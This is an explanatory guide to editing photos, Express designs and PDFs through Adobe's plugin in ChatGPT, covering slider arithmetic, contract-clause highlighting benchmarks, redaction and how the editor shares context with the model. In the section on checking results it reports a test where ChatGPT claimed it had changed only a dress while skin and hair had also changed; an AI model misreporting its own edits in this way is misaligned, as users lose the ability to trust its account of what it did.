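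All this favors an early handoff for any job that will need layers. The user can remove the napkin in ChatGPT with one brushstroke and a one-sentence prompt, then adjust the color in Photoshop, where an adjustment layer keeps the change editable. The user should keep the original file in either case, since ChatGPT may return only a flat copy.

Adobe says the plugin can turn a design into a print-ready PDF, and it probably can for a party invitation on a home printer. A commercial printer may also ask for a particular color profile and for bleed, the strip of extra image around the edge that allows for inaccurate trimming. A designer can set both in InDesign and check them in Acrobat before sending the file.

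### Which route for which job

These suggestions assume that the file is one the user is willing to send to both OpenAI and Adobe.

| Job | Start with | Why | Change route when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten a whole holiday photo | A prompt, then a slider | The goal is easy to name and applies everywhere | One area, such as a face, needs different treatment; select it in the side panel |
| Make one of three cups slightly warmer | Brush and slider in the side panel | Both the place and the degree are hard to describe | The slider doesn't go far enough, or the edge of the cup needs a fine mask; use Photoshop |
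| Remove a stray object | Brush, then a prompt | The brush shows which object, and the request is short | The edit has changed the surroundings; go back to the saved copy and use Photoshop |
| Give 40 product photos the same look | A prompt | One instruction covers the set | The first result is wrong; correct it before the rest go through. Finish the main picture in Photoshop |
| Correct a date in a PDF | The side panel | Retyping a date is quicker than explaining where it is | The same date appears throughout; ask for the change in a prompt and check each place |
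| Build a poster from several photos for a commercial printer | Photoshop or InDesign | The parts must stay separate, and the printer may have its own requirements | A small side job comes up, such as a quick mood board; use the plugin for that |

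## Editing an image or a design in the side panel

Adobe's example for the image editor is a photo of a latte on a coffee table, meant for a social media post, with a stray napkin in the shot. The user removes the napkin, then brightens the cup to make it stand out more. Both edits start with a brushstroke and a short request, but the first is a generative edit and the second is an adjustment edit, and they go wrong in different ways.

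### The latte, step by step

Stout quotes Pradeep's description of the user's steps, from opening the picture to moving the sliders. The other two columns in the table below follow from how tool calls work in general, and the last row is added to complete the sequence.

| Step | The user | ChatGPT | Adobe's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Attaches the photo and opens it in the side panel | Passes the photo to the plugin | Displays the photo with its editing controls |
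| Mark the napkin | Brushes over it | Has nothing to do yet | Turns the brushstroke into a selection |
| Remove it | Types "remove the napkin from the table" | Picks a suitable tool and sends the request | Generates new table surface in the selected area |
| Mark the cup | Brushes over it | Has nothing to do yet | Makes the cup the new selection |
| Adjust it | Asks for a change in brightness and contrast | Picks a tool and the starting values | Changes the cup's pixels and shows a slider for each setting |
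| Fine-tune | Moves the sliders until the cup looks right | Doesn't need to choose any numbers | Recalculates the cup with the new values |
| Save | Downloads the finished picture | Shows the picture or a link to it | Writes the file |

Pradeep doesn't say which button opens the panel. If none is obvious, it's worth attaching a single picture and trying "@Adobe open this photo in the image editor". Adobe (2026), in its instructions for retouching portraits in bulk, mentions an offer of interactive editing for single images but tells the assistant never to make that offer during the bulk job. If the panel won't load in Safari, it may work in Chrome. PhotoshopCAFE's *How to use Photoshop inside ChatGPT* describes a "device not yet supported" error that appeared in Safari with the earlier Photoshop app and went away in Chrome on a desktop computer.

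The stroke over the napkin should include its shadow, or the shadow may remain after the napkin is removed. The stroke over the cup should stop at the edge of the china, and the user has to decide whether to include the saucer. Removing the napkin first, as Pradeep does, also makes sense because if the removal goes badly, the user can go back to the original photograph without losing any work on the cup.

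### New pixels for the napkin, new values for the cup

The photo doesn't show the part of the table under the napkin, so Adobe's model has to generate that area based on the surrounding wood, and a second attempt may look different. Pradeep mentions sliders only for the cup, which makes sense because removing an object isn't a matter of degree. If the new patch looks wrong, the user has to undo it and try again, perhaps with a wider brushstroke.

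The cup's pixels already exist, and brightness and contrast only change their values. An ordinary digital picture stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A simple formula shows what the sliders do. It is an illustration and not Adobe's algorithm:

new value = c × (old value − 128) + 128 + b

Here b is the brightness, which raises every value by the same amount, and c is the contrast, which moves values away from 128, the middle of the range. Suppose the user sets b to 10 and c to 1.2. A light brown pixel on the cup changes like this:

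| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old value | 180 | 150 | 120 |
| Distance from 128 | 52 | 22 | −8 |
| Distance × 1.2 | 62.4 | 26.4 | −9.6 |
| New value, after adding 128 and 10 and rounding | 200 | 164 | 128 |

The pixel gets lighter, and the gap between its red and blue values grows from 60 to 72, so the brown also looks a little richer. The same settings always give the same result, whereas the request to fill in the table can give different results each time.

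Adjustment edits can still destroy detail. Two pixels in the milk foam with red values of 230 and 245 would come out at 260 and 278. The maximum is 255, so the software has to store both as 255, and the difference between them is lost. If this happens to all three colors, that part of the foam becomes flat white, and darkening the saved picture later only turns it gray.

For the same reason, it is better to move an existing slider back than to type "a bit less contrast". Adobe's instructions for editing photos in batches translate "boost contrast" into +30 on Adobe's own scale. Adobe also warns there that any earlier contrast change is already in the pixels, so the new change is applied on top of it. In the formula above, applying a contrast of 1.2 twice amounts to 1.44. The side panel may handle this better, but moving the slider back avoids the problem if the panel still calculates from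 the earlier picture.

### Why the sliders change with the request

A scoped control limits this arithmetic to the selection. Editing software commonly does so with a mask, which gives every pixel a number m between 0 (not selected) and 1 (fully selected):

final value = m × edited value + (1 − m) × old value

For the pixel above, the red value is 200 inside the selection and stays at 180 outside it. At a soft edge where m is 0.5, it becomes 190, so the cup has no hard outline. This is also a general illustration, since Adobe hasn't described how its panel treats edges.

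The editor shows different sliders for different edits. A request to change brightness and contrast, for example, brings up two sliders. Photoshop has far too many settings to show them all beside a chat. Even the version of the plugin for Claude had separate tools for exposure, color temperature, highlights and about a dozen other adjustments, according to PromptArmor's *Adobe for creativity Connector Risk*.

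Each edit can also apply to either part of the image or all of it. For the December app, Adobe's *Edit with Photoshop in ChatGPT* (2025) describes adding a retro effect to only the sky, then film grain to the whole picture. The user can then fine-tune each effect with sliders.

The slider labels hint at how ChatGPT interpreted the request. A photographer testing the December app for Digital Camera World's *ChatGPT Photoshopped this photo for me* asked for the look of Kodachrome, a color film. ChatGPT agreed but supplied a slider for a tritone effect, which maps the shadows, midtones and highlights to three colors and has little to do with Kodachrome. No setting of that slider would have given her the look she wanted. When the labels don't match the request, it is better to rephrase the request before moving any sliders.

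### Making a flyer with Adobe Express

Suppose the café that served the latte wants a flyer for a tasting. In its instructions for designing from a template, Adobe sets out how the assistant should handle the job by prompt. They were written before the new editor and require the user to sign in. With the side panel added, the procedure looks like this:

1. Type "@Adobe make a flyer for a latte tasting on Saturday, December 12, at 10 a.m." ChatGPT searches the Express templates for the type of design and keeps the date and time for the text.
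2. Choose a template from the gallery, which shows up to 24 at a time. Ask for more if none of them fits. ChatGPT must wait for the user's choice, even if one template looks perfect.
3. Ask ChatGPT to fill in the text, giving the exact wording. Then open the design in the side panel and correct any small mistakes there, if the panel allows it.
4. Ask for a new background color. ChatGPT will interpret a phrase such as "coral pink" for itself, so a café with a brand color should give its hex code, for example #FF6F61.
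5. Check the size and shape of the page before doing any more work on it.
6. Ask for a PDF, or open the design in Express to continue there.

The color tool may return several versions of the flyer with different backgrounds. Each is a separate document, so the user should tell ChatGPT which one to keep before asking for anything else.

Pictures are harder to replace. The tool for this generates a new picture from a description and can't use an uploaded photograph. It replaces one picture at a time and isn't available everywhere. If the café asks for "our latte" on the flyer, it may get a convincing picture of a different drink. To use a real photograph, the owner can look for a way to replace the picture by hand in the panel, or open the flyer in Express and add the photograph there.

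It is less clear what people can change by hand in a design than in a photograph. Stout introduces the image and design editors together, but he describes selecting a part only for images and names no controls for text or layout. The best hint is in Anthropic's *Adobe*, the directory listing for the Claude version, which mentions a "live editor" for designs. The ChatGPT editor may well offer the same controls, but the listing doesn't cover that version.

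| Change to the flyer | By prompt | By hand in the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a template | ChatGPT searches, but may not choose | Confirmed, in the gallery in the chat |
| Select one part | The user has to describe it | Described only for images |
| Edit the text | Yes | Listed for Claude |
| Change colors | Yes, for the background | Listed for Claude; Stout mentions color sliders without a design example |
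| Replace a picture | Sometimes, with a generated one | Listed for Claude |
| Resize a picture within the design | Not in the instructions | Listed for Claude |
| Resize the whole page | Not in the instructions | Not described |
| Export | PDF, if the tool is available | Not described |

It is safest to choose the right format at the start because of the gap in the second-to-last row. Someone who needs an Instagram story should ask for an Instagram story template, not a flyer. Adobe has a separate skill for resizing photos and videos, but it reframes the picture by default. If the café exported its flyer as a picture and resized it with this skill, the new frame could cut off the date. For a second format, it is better to resize the design in Express, where the text and pictures are still separate, or to start from another template.

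The PDF tool exports only the first page unless ChatGPT requests more, so someone with a two-page menu needs to ask for both pages and check that the PDF includes them. PDFs can't preserve animation, so animated designs have to go to Express instead. Adobe deletes the design after 12 hours. Anyone who wants to edit a flyer later can open it in Express and save it there before then, because the PDF alone is much harder to redesign.

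### Checking the result

The most detailed published test is a video by the photography teacher Anthony Morganti, who tried the earlier Photoshop app. That app had no brush, so it had to work out the selection from his words. Fstoppers' *Photoshop Inside ChatGPT* reports that it changed the color of a robe quickly and fairly cleanly. But when he asked for a blue dress, the model's skin and hair changed color too. Siddiqui's *Photoshop in ChatGPT*, which describes the same video, reports that ChatGPT said it had changed only the dress. Users therefore need to check the picture itself, even when ChatGPT describes the edit.

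A brush should reduce this kind of spill, but a careless stroke can still cover part of the table. With an adjustment edit, the user can easily check by dragging the slider all the way to one end and watching which parts of the picture change. If the table around the cup goes white along with the cup, the selection is too big, and the user can put the slider back and brush again.

Sliders can't show whether a generative edit changed other parts of the image, so the user has to compare the result with the original. Switching between the two at full size is usually enough. For important pictures, the user can run a more sensitive test in Photoshop by putting the two versions on separate layers, lining them up, and setting the upper layer's blending mode to Difference. Identical pixels turn black. Faint specks may come from file compression, but a visible shape outside the napkin area means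 something else changed.

Invented texture is easiest to spot where a pattern crosses the edge of the patch. In the latte picture, the user can follow a line of wood grain or the gap between two boards across the patch. If the line stops or bends, or the same knot appears twice, the model has filled the patch badly. A patch on a plain white table is less likely to show errors. Even a plausible patch can mislead buyers in a photograph of something for sale. Removing a price sticker from a ceramic cup, for example, might also remove a crack underneath it, and the buyer couldn't tell.

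Faces need the strictest rule. Adobe's bulk portrait instructions forbid generative edits to faces, skin, hair, bodies and clothing, and allow them only for small background flaws such as dust spots. The same rule makes sense in the side panel, at least when the picture has to remain a true likeness. If a customer is sitting behind the latte, the brushstroke should stay well away from her. Someone who knows her should compare the result with the original, because a stranger may not notice a small change to an eye or a mouth.

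Lettering can fail in a similar way. A model that redraws part of a café's logo may produce shapes that only resemble letters, so the user should compare any lettering near the edit with the original, letter by letter. Text in an Express template consists of real characters, so the more likely mistakes are a wrong date, a leftover line from the template or a sentence that no longer fits its box. The user should read the whole exported flyer, including the small print.

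An image can lose resolution without looking different on a screen. In the batch photo skill, Adobe makes a quick preview at most 1,200 pixels long and returns to the full-size original only for the final version. A phone picture of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels would shrink to 1,200 × 900, which leaves 9% of the pixels. At 300 pixels per inch, a common standard for printing, it would print 4 inches wide instead of 13. Adobe's instructions exclude the preview from the final files, but a user could still save the wrong image from the chat. The Digital Camera World photographer never found a way to export her edit at full resolution, although Adobe had indicated that it was possible. The file's properties on the computer show its dimensions, which should match the original's unless the user has cropped the picture.

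Finally, ChatGPT may apply a change to the wrong version. In Adobe's design workflow, every edit returns a new document, and the next edit has to start from the latest one. If ChatGPT starts from an older one, the result will show the newest change but lack an earlier one. In the latte picture, the cup would be brighter but the napkin would be back. You can catch this by checking after each edit that the previous one is still there.

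The risk grows when the user edits the picture outside the chat and uploads it again. Morganti repaired a bad selection in Photoshop on the web but couldn't save the repair to ChatGPT. He had to download the picture and upload it again, which puts two similar pictures in the same conversation. Adobe's new panel may make this less common. When it is necessary, the user can give the repaired file a clear name, such as "latte-no-napkin", and upload it to a new chat.

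### Whether the picture shows that AI changed it

Content Credentials are data attached to a file that record how someone made or edited it, in a form that reveals tampering. A viewer can use them to see whether a picture came from a camera, an AI model or editing software. The finished latte image may or may not have them.

Adobe's descriptions differ on which pictures get credentials automatically. On its Firefly help page, Adobe promises them for pictures in which Firefly generated 100% of the pixels. The latte doesn't qualify, because most of it came from a camera. Adobe's *Content Credentials overview*, updated in April 2026, is broader and covers content generated with Firefly and its APIs, which let other software use Firefly. An October 2024 version of the Firefly page was broader still, and listed Generative Fill, which fills a selected area of a picture, among the features that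 added credentials automatically. None of these pages mentions the ChatGPT plugin.

The brightness edit alone almost certainly adds no credentials. Digital Camera World reported that Adobe didn't apply them to pictures from the December app, which made only adjustment edits. The napkin edit is less certain, but under the 100% rule it probably wouldn't add any either. A picture that Firefly generated from scratch for the same post should have them.

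Users can check a file with the Inspect tool on Adobe's Content Authenticity site. For a picture made with Firefly, it should show who issued the credentials, the date, the software and the AI tool. It won't show a full edit history, because Adobe lists Firefly actions only as "Created" or "Other edits". Missing credentials don't prove that no AI was used, since a screenshot, for example, doesn't keep the attached data.

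This may not matter for a café's social media post. A newspaper or photography competition may require people to disclose that they removed an object. If so, the user should mention the removal in the caption or entry form and keep the original image. Photographers whose cameras record credentials, such as the Leica M11-P, should check that the edited copy still has them before sending it, because Adobe doesn't say whether the plugin preserves them.

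## Editing and marking up a PDF

A freelancer who receives a contract as a PDF may want to correct a line, highlight the parts about money, or remove a bank account number before passing the file on. These edits affect the file differently, though they can look similar in the side panel. Retyping a line changes the page. A highlight sits on top of the page and can be removed without altering it, while a proper redaction permanently deletes the text.

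### Why a PDF is hard to edit

The PDF format exists to make a page look the same on every screen and printer. To do this, the file fixes each glyph (the drawn shape of a letter or digit) at a position on the page. In simplified form, the instructions for one line of a contract might be:

1. Use the font Garamond at 11 points.
2. Go to the point 72 across and 540 up.
3. Draw "Payment is due within 30 days of the date of".

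Positions are measured from the bottom left corner in points, with 72 points to an inch, so this line starts one inch from the left edge and 7.5 inches up. The next line has its own position. Some PDFs contain tags recording that the two lines belong to one paragraph, or that a block of figures is a table, but the format doesn't require them.

Editing software has to infer a PDF's paragraphs from the spacing of the text. Acrobat groups neighboring lines into a text box and rewraps the words inside it. Changing "30 days" to "14 days" is easy because the new text takes up the same room. Adding a sentence is riskier because the box may grow into the text below, and the text won't flow onto the next page as it would in Word. For changes of more than a few words, it is safer to ask for the original Word file, or to convert the PDF to Word and check the layout.

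Fonts cause a different problem. To save space, a PDF often includes font data only for the characters that appear in it. Suppose a contract's fee changes from $1,250 to $1,750 and there is no 7 elsewhere in the file. Unless the editor has the same font, it has to use a 7 from a different one. A mismatched digit in a contract fee looks like tampering, so it's worth zooming in on any number after retyping it.

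A scanned page is a picture of text, so software has to recognize the words through optical character recognition (OCR) before anyone can edit or highlight them. A quick test is to try selecting a word with the cursor, which won't work on a plain scan. OCR can misread a smudged 3 as an 8, and the error then carries over into the model's answers about the document. In its instructions for the early Acrobat app in ChatGPT, Adobe told users who extracted data from a scan to check that the recognized text or table looked accurate. This check is still worthwhile, especially for amounts and dates.

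### What to type and what to do by hand

For PDF tasks other than the text edits and highlights Stout describes, the best guides are older or cover another assistant. Adobe's *Acrobat for ChatGPT overview*, updated in April 2026, gives a prompt and a manual step for each task in the earlier Acrobat app. To reorder pages, for example, the user typed a request and then dragged the page thumbnails into place. The Claude version divides the work similarly. According to *Adobe adds Acrobat to Claude plugin, plans Gemini integration* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), users type requests to combine, split or convert files, and use an Acrobat editor to reorder pages, change text and add comments.

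| Task | By prompt | By hand in the panel | In Acrobat itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a few words | In the earlier app, the prompt opened the editor | Yes | Better for longer changes |
| Highlight passages | Yes, as in Adobe's contract example | Yes | Also possible |
| Add comments | Not described | In the earlier app and in Claude | Also possible |
| Reorder pages | In the earlier app, as a first step | In the earlier app and in Claude | Also possible |
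| Combine, split, compress or convert files | In the earlier app | The user checked the result or chose the settings | Also possible |
| Redact | In the earlier app and in Claude | In the earlier app, the user selected the text and applied the redaction | Needed if ChatGPT must not see the text |
| Make a scan searchable | The earlier app could extract data from scans | Not described | Yes, on a paid plan |
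| Compare two versions | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, in Acrobat Pro |
| Sign a file or add a password | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

The last column is based on Adobe's description of Acrobat Pro and its guide to Acrobat's AI Assistant, *Edit PDFs with AI chat*. The assistant can add a signature in the free Acrobat Reader, but OCR and passwords require a paid plan.

A function marked "not listed" may still be available in the current plugin. Adobe's September guide gives only sample workflows, and none of them involves editing an existing PDF. Asking the plugin is the quickest way to find out whether it has a function.

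### Finding the payment clauses in a contract

In Adobe's example, a freelancer highlights the paragraph about payment terms in a contract, then asks ChatGPT to have the plugin highlight other sections about payments or invoicing. A model has to identify the relevant passages, and an Acrobat tool has to mark them.

The first job requires judgment. "The Client shall pay each invoice within 30 days" is an easy case. A termination clause such as "only work accepted before the notice date is chargeable" matters just as much to the freelancer but doesn't mention payment or invoices. Two careful readers could disagree about whether to include a clause on travel costs.

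Marking up a PDF is more mechanical. A highlight is a separate object in the PDF that stores a color and the areas to cover, usually one rectangle per line of text. The tool needs the passage's exact location to place the highlight. If ChatGPT gives it a quotation that differs from the contract by one word, the tool may find nothing or the wrong place. ChatGPT's answer could then mention a clause that isn't highlighted in the file.

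Adobe doesn't say which company's software searches the PDF in this example. Abu-Fadel explains that in the Claude version's Document Review feature, Claude analyzes the document and places its recommendations in Adobe's editor, so ChatGPT probably does the searching here. By contrast, Adobe says Acrobat's own AI Assistant finds text by meaning or appearance, shows a preview and asks for confirmation before it changes the file.

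Adobe doesn't promise such a preview in ChatGPT, but a user can get much the same protection by splitting the request:

1. Highlight the payment paragraph in the panel. Ask ChatGPT to list every other passage that affects how much the freelancer earns, when the money is due, or whether the client can hold it back. Ask for clause numbers and exact words.
2. Check the list against the contract, and add or remove passages.
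3. Ask ChatGPT to have the plugin highlight the passages on the corrected list and nothing else.
4. Go through the PDF and count the highlights.

The wording in the first step is broader than "payments or invoicing", so it should also cover deductions, deposits and conditions. It will probably include a few irrelevant passages, but these are easy to remove in the second step.

### Why a missed clause is worse than an extra highlight

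Suppose the contract contains 12 relevant passages. ChatGPT marks 10, of which 9 are right. These numbers are invented, but they show the two measures that researchers use for this kind of task:

precision = correct highlights ÷ all highlights = 9 ÷ 10 = 90%

recall = correct highlights ÷ all relevant passages = 9 ÷ 12 = 75%

The wrong highlight might be a sentence promising to "credit" the freelancer in print, which has nothing to do with money. Reading it wastes a few seconds. The three missed passages might be a cap on travel expenses, a clause that lets the client withhold the fee until it accepts the work, and a rule on interest for late payments in a schedule at the back. A freelancer who overlooks the clause on withholding the fee could finish the job and wait months to be paid.

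Missed passages are also harder to notice than the wrong highlight, because they look like all the other unmarked text. Calculating recall requires knowing about all 12 passages, which means reading the whole contract. For a freelance contract of four or five pages, that is the best check anyway. For a longer one, searching the text for "pay", "fee", "invoice", "expense", "deduct" and the currency sign will catch some of what the model missed, but not clauses that use none of these terms.

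High recall alone is easy to achieve, since highlighting the entire contract would score 100%. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, tested an older language model, RoBERTa, that returned too much text. CUAD is a collection of commercial contracts in which trained law students, supervised by lawyers, marked 41 types of clause. Tekin chose settings meant to find 90% of the marked passages, and on 102 test contracts the model found 82.2%. But it returned 30,464 pieces of text, about 300 per contract, and only about a fifth of them matched a marked passage, so a freelancer would be better off reading the contract.

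### How well other systems find clauses

No published test measures how well ChatGPT finds clauses with Adobe's plugin, but tests of other systems on related tasks give a rough idea of which mistakes to expect.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ContractEval*, ran 19 models on the same 102 contracts. Each model received a whole contract and a question, such as whether one party must buy a minimum amount. It had to return the exact sentences that answered the question, or "no related clause". About 70% of the questions had no answer in the contract. The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall:

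F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The invented contract above would score 0.82. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.641 and its smaller version 0.644, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.523 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.497. Liu and colleagues also report F2, a variant that gives more weight to recall. GPT-4.1's two scores imply a precision of about 60% and a recall of about 69%.

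An answer that covered only part of the marked passage counted as a miss. GPT-4.1's rate of false "no related clause" answers was only 7.1%, which suggests that many of its misses were incomplete answers. These do less harm in a highlighted contract, because highlighting part of a clause still draws the reader's attention to the rest.

Scores varied widely by type of clause. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 on the names of the parties and the governing law, but close to zero on unlimited liability and on the notice needed to stop a contract from renewing. The 41 types did not include payment terms; the closest were revenue sharing, price restrictions and minimum purchases.

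*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) did include payment terms and used newer models. Six models each extracted 26 kinds of information from 24 public contracts, and the researchers compared the answers with labels from at least two lawyers per contract.

| Model, from highest recall to lowest | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 68.6% | 0.78 |
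| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8% | 69.3% | 0.78 |
| Olava Extract | 87.4% | 81.2% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.2% | 77.7% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.0% | 78.3% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.5% | 74.5% | 0.80 |

The researchers work for Onit, the company that built Olava Extract, the model with the best F1. They ran each contract once and did no significance tests, so small gaps between the models mean little. Their scores also aren't comparable with those in *ContractEval*, because they accepted any answer that overlapped with the lawyers' passage for most kinds of information, and picked contracts that seemed to contain nearly everything on the list.

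All six models had higher recall than precision, unlike in the invented example. At GPT-5.4's rates, a contract with 12 relevant passages would get about 16 highlights, 11 of them correct, and one relevant passage would be missed. Prompted models also marked too much in *PolicyGuard* (2026), where they checked five contracts against an organization's policies. They caught between 55% and 96% of the real conflicts, but typically only 15% to 50% of their warnings were correct.

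The models had trouble extracting financial terms. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.475 on the payment term (how long the client has to pay), while the other five models scored between 0.80 and 0.90. No model scored above 0.629 on payment frequency or above 0.476 on the contract's annual value. Lincoln and colleagues think this is partly because the contracts may describe payment schedules informally. Each score is based on at most 24 contracts, so one model's low score on one item could be due to chance. Extracting the right figure is also harder than highlighting the paragraph that contains it.

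OpenAI has since released newer models, which may well do better. A freelancer should still expect some unnecessary highlights and perhaps one missed clause, and should read the contract before signing it.

### Covering text is not redaction

Drawing a black rectangle over a bank account number hides it on the screen, but the number is still in the file, and anyone can select and copy it. Changing the text to white or highlighting it in black has the same flaw. Proper redaction deletes the text and leaves a blank or black area in its place.

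In the earlier Acrobat app, redaction took two steps. The user selected text or areas, then applied the redactions. If the user only selected them, everything stayed in the file. Applied redactions can't be undone, at least in Acrobat's own AI Assistant, according to Adobe's *Edit PDFs with chat*, so it is best to work on a copy.

Deleting the number with the text editor isn't a safe substitute, because PDF software can save a change by adding it to the end of the file, which leaves the old version of the page recoverable. After OCR, a scanned page contains the number in both the image and a layer of invisible text, and it has to be removed from both.

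The problem of recall also applies to "Redact sensitive information", the prompt that Adobe suggests. Software that finds 19 of 20 client names has a recall of 95% but leaves one name in the document. A person has to read every page before the file goes out. They should also search the downloaded copy for each name and number, then try copying text from under the black areas.

### Signed contracts and changed terms

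A digital signature shows whether a file has changed since it was signed. The signing software calculates a short fingerprint of the file's contents and seals it with a key that only the signer holds. When somebody opens the PDF, the PDF reader recalculates the fingerprint. If even one digit of the signed contents has changed, the fingerprints won't match and the reader will report the signature as invalid.

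Some signers permit later comments or form entries, so a signature may stay valid after a highlight, though not after a retyped line. But the plugin may rewrite the whole file when it saves, in which case any edit would invalidate the signature. It is safer to highlight a copy and leave the signed original unchanged.

A picture of a handwritten signature gives no such protection. Someone could use the panel to change the fee above it, and the page would look as if the client had signed for the new amount. Once anyone has signed, changes should go in a written amendment that both sides sign.

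Even in an unsigned draft, a revised line can contradict another clause. Suppose the freelancer changes the payment period in clause 4 from 30 days to 14, but clause 11 still charges interest "from the 31st day after the invoice date". A client who pays on day 30 is then 16 days late but owes no interest. A schedule at the back may also repeat the old period. Before changing a term, it helps to ask ChatGPT for every place that mentions it or depends on it, including definitions and references to the clause number. ChatGPT may again miss some, so the freelancer should reread the clauses on money afterward.

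The client also needs to know what changed. A retyped line in a PDF looks like the rest of the page, and PDFs don't have tracked changes as Word does. During a negotiation, a comment beside the clause ("14 days instead of 30?") is clearer and leaves the wording unchanged until both sides agree. If the other side returns a new PDF, Acrobat Pro can compare it with the old one and show any differences, including any nobody mentioned.

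## How the conversation and the editor share context

According to Stout, requests in the chat affect what Adobe's editor shows, and edits made in the editor are passed back to the chat, so the user doesn't have to upload or explain anything again. For this to work, OpenAI's model, the on-screen editor and Adobe's server all need the same information about the picture, and each starts with only part of it.

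OpenAI documents the general method for every company that builds a plugin. The description below follows that documentation as of the end of August 2026, a month before Adobe's editors came out. Adobe may have built parts of its panel differently.

### From a tool call to an editor on the screen

MCP, the standard that carries tool calls between ChatGPT and Adobe, originally handled data and text. An open extension called MCP Apps adds interfaces by defining how a server attaches a small web page to a tool and how that page exchanges messages with the host, in this case ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* (2026) dates ChatGPT's compatibility with MCP Apps to February 2026.

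According to OpenAI, an interface reaches the screen like this:

1. The partner's server gives ChatGPT a list of its tools. A tool that opens an editor has a field called `_meta.ui.resourceUri`, which holds the address of an interface resource, meaning the web page to display.
2. The user attaches a photo and makes a request, and the model calls the tool. ChatGPT passes along a file reference with a `file_id`, which identifies the photo, and a `download_url`, a link from which the server can fetch it.
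3. The server sends back a tool result. It can contain `structuredContent` (organized data), `content` (usually text) and `_meta` (extra data for the interface).
4. ChatGPT loads the web page in an isolated frame, or iframe, which is a page displayed inside another page.
5. The page introduces itself with `ui/initialize`, and ChatGPT hands it the result through `ui/notifications/tool-result`.

Some tools need the user's approval. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has waited for that approval before passing the tool's input, such as the file reference, to the frame.

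The editor runs in isolation, so it can't read the conversation around it. Each plugin's interface has its own web address, and the partner must declare which other sites the interface will contact. The editor and ChatGPT communicate only through messages, each of which names a function and supplies the details. If Adobe's programmers hadn't written a message for slider movements, the model would receive no information when a user moved a slider.

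OpenAI also advises developers to separate the tools that process data from the tools that display an interface. If every tool call brings its own interface, ChatGPT may reload the frame too often. In an image editor, a reload could wipe out a brush selection the user had just made.

### What the editor can send back

Once the editor is open, it has four main ways to act on the user's changes. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

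| Function | What it does | Possible use in an image editor |
|---|---|---|
| `tools/call` | Runs one of the partner's tools | Recalculate the cup after a slider moves |
| `window.openai.setWidgetState` | Saves the current state of the interface | Remember which sliders are open |
| `ui/message` | Posts a message in the conversation | A button that asks ChatGPT to suggest a caption |
| `ui/update-model-context` | Updates the information available to the model | Report that the cup is now selected |

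`ui/message` adds a message to the chat, much as if the user had typed it, while `ui/update-model-context` only gives the model information to use the next time it answers. An editor that used `ui/message` every time the user moved a brightness slider would fill the chat with messages.

Stout's wording suggests that Adobe may handle images and PDFs differently. He says edits "stay in context" as people move between the editor and the chat, which sounds automatic. For PDFs, he says users can revise or highlight text and then "send" the context back to ChatGPT, which sounds like a separate step. If so, someone working on a contract may need to find a send button before asking ChatGPT about a highlighted passage.

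OpenAI also tells developers where to keep each kind of information. The master copy of the finished work belongs on the partner's server. Temporary details, such as the selected object or an open menu, belong in the interface. Preferences that should last between conversations belong in storage that the partner controls. When the user makes a change, the interface should call a tool, the server should check and save the change, and the interface should then display what the server returns. This keeps the picture in the panel the same as the saved one.

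### What the model can read

A tool result can hold both data for the model and data that only the editor receives. The interface's saved state can too, if the developer uses the structure OpenAI recommends for images.

| Field | Where it belongs | Can the model read it? | Can the editor read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `structuredContent` | Tool result | Yes | Yes |
| `content` | Tool result | Yes | Yes |
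| `_meta` | Tool result | No | Yes |
| `modelContent` | Saved interface state | Yes | Yes |
| `privateContent` | Saved interface state | No | Yes |
| `imageIds` | Saved interface state | Yes, and it receives the images on later turns | Yes |

The model reads `structuredContent` word for word, so OpenAI tells developers to keep it short. The outline of a brushstroke might take thousands of coordinates, which would be needed to draw the selection on screen but useless to the model. A sensible developer would put the outline in `_meta` and give the model only a short name for it.

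The model can't read the data in `_meta`, but that data still passes through ChatGPT, which forwards it to the frame. Anyone deciding whether to upload a confidential file should therefore treat these fields like the rest of the conversation.

Developers can also use a field called `_meta.ui.visibility` to make each tool available to the model, the interface or both. The default is both. If a developer reserved a slider's tool for the interface, the user could move the slider by hand, but ChatGPT would need another tool to make the same change from a prompt.

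### One brightness edit, message by message

The table below follows one edit to the cup in Adobe's latte photo. The functions and fields come from OpenAI's documentation. The file names, version numbers and settings are illustrative, and Adobe's real messages may look different.

| Step | From and to | Function or field | Simplified contents | Can the model read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ChatGPT to Adobe's server | Tool call | Open `file_123` in the editor | Yes |
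| 2 | Adobe's server to ChatGPT and the editor | `structuredContent` | Image `img_7`, version 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Adobe's server to the editor | `_meta` | Link to a preview picture | No |
| 4 | Editor to ChatGPT | `ui/update-model-context` | `img_7`, version 1; selection `sel_3`, "cup" | Yes |
| 5 | Editor to Adobe's server | `tools/call` | Set the brightness of `sel_3` to +12 | The editor shouldn't rely on it |
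| 6 | Adobe's server to the editor | Tool result | Saved as version 2 | The editor shouldn't rely on it |
| 7 | Editor to ChatGPT | `ui/update-model-context` | `img_7`, version 2; `sel_3`, "cup"; brightness +12 | Yes |
| 8 | User to ChatGPT | Prompt | "Now make it slightly warmer" | Yes |
| 9 | ChatGPT to Adobe's server | Tool call | In `img_7`, version 2, raise the warmth of `sel_3` by 8 | Yes |

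Steps 5 and 6 make the edit, and step 7 adds it to the model's context. OpenAI recommends `ui/update-model-context` whenever the model needs information about a selection or an edit in progress. If step 7 failed, the cup would still be brighter on the screen, but the model would start step 8 with the information from step 4.

The user's prompt in step 8 doesn't name the picture, the cup or the brightness. ChatGPT can fill in all of that from step 7.

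### Why a reference and a few numbers can be enough

The message in step 7 could be as short as this:

`{"image":"img_7","version":2,"selection":"sel_3","label":"cup","brightness":12}`

That message is 79 characters long. A phone photo might be 4 MB, about 50,000 times as large. The message can be short because Adobe's server already has the photo, so ChatGPT only needs to specify which photo to use and what to do next.

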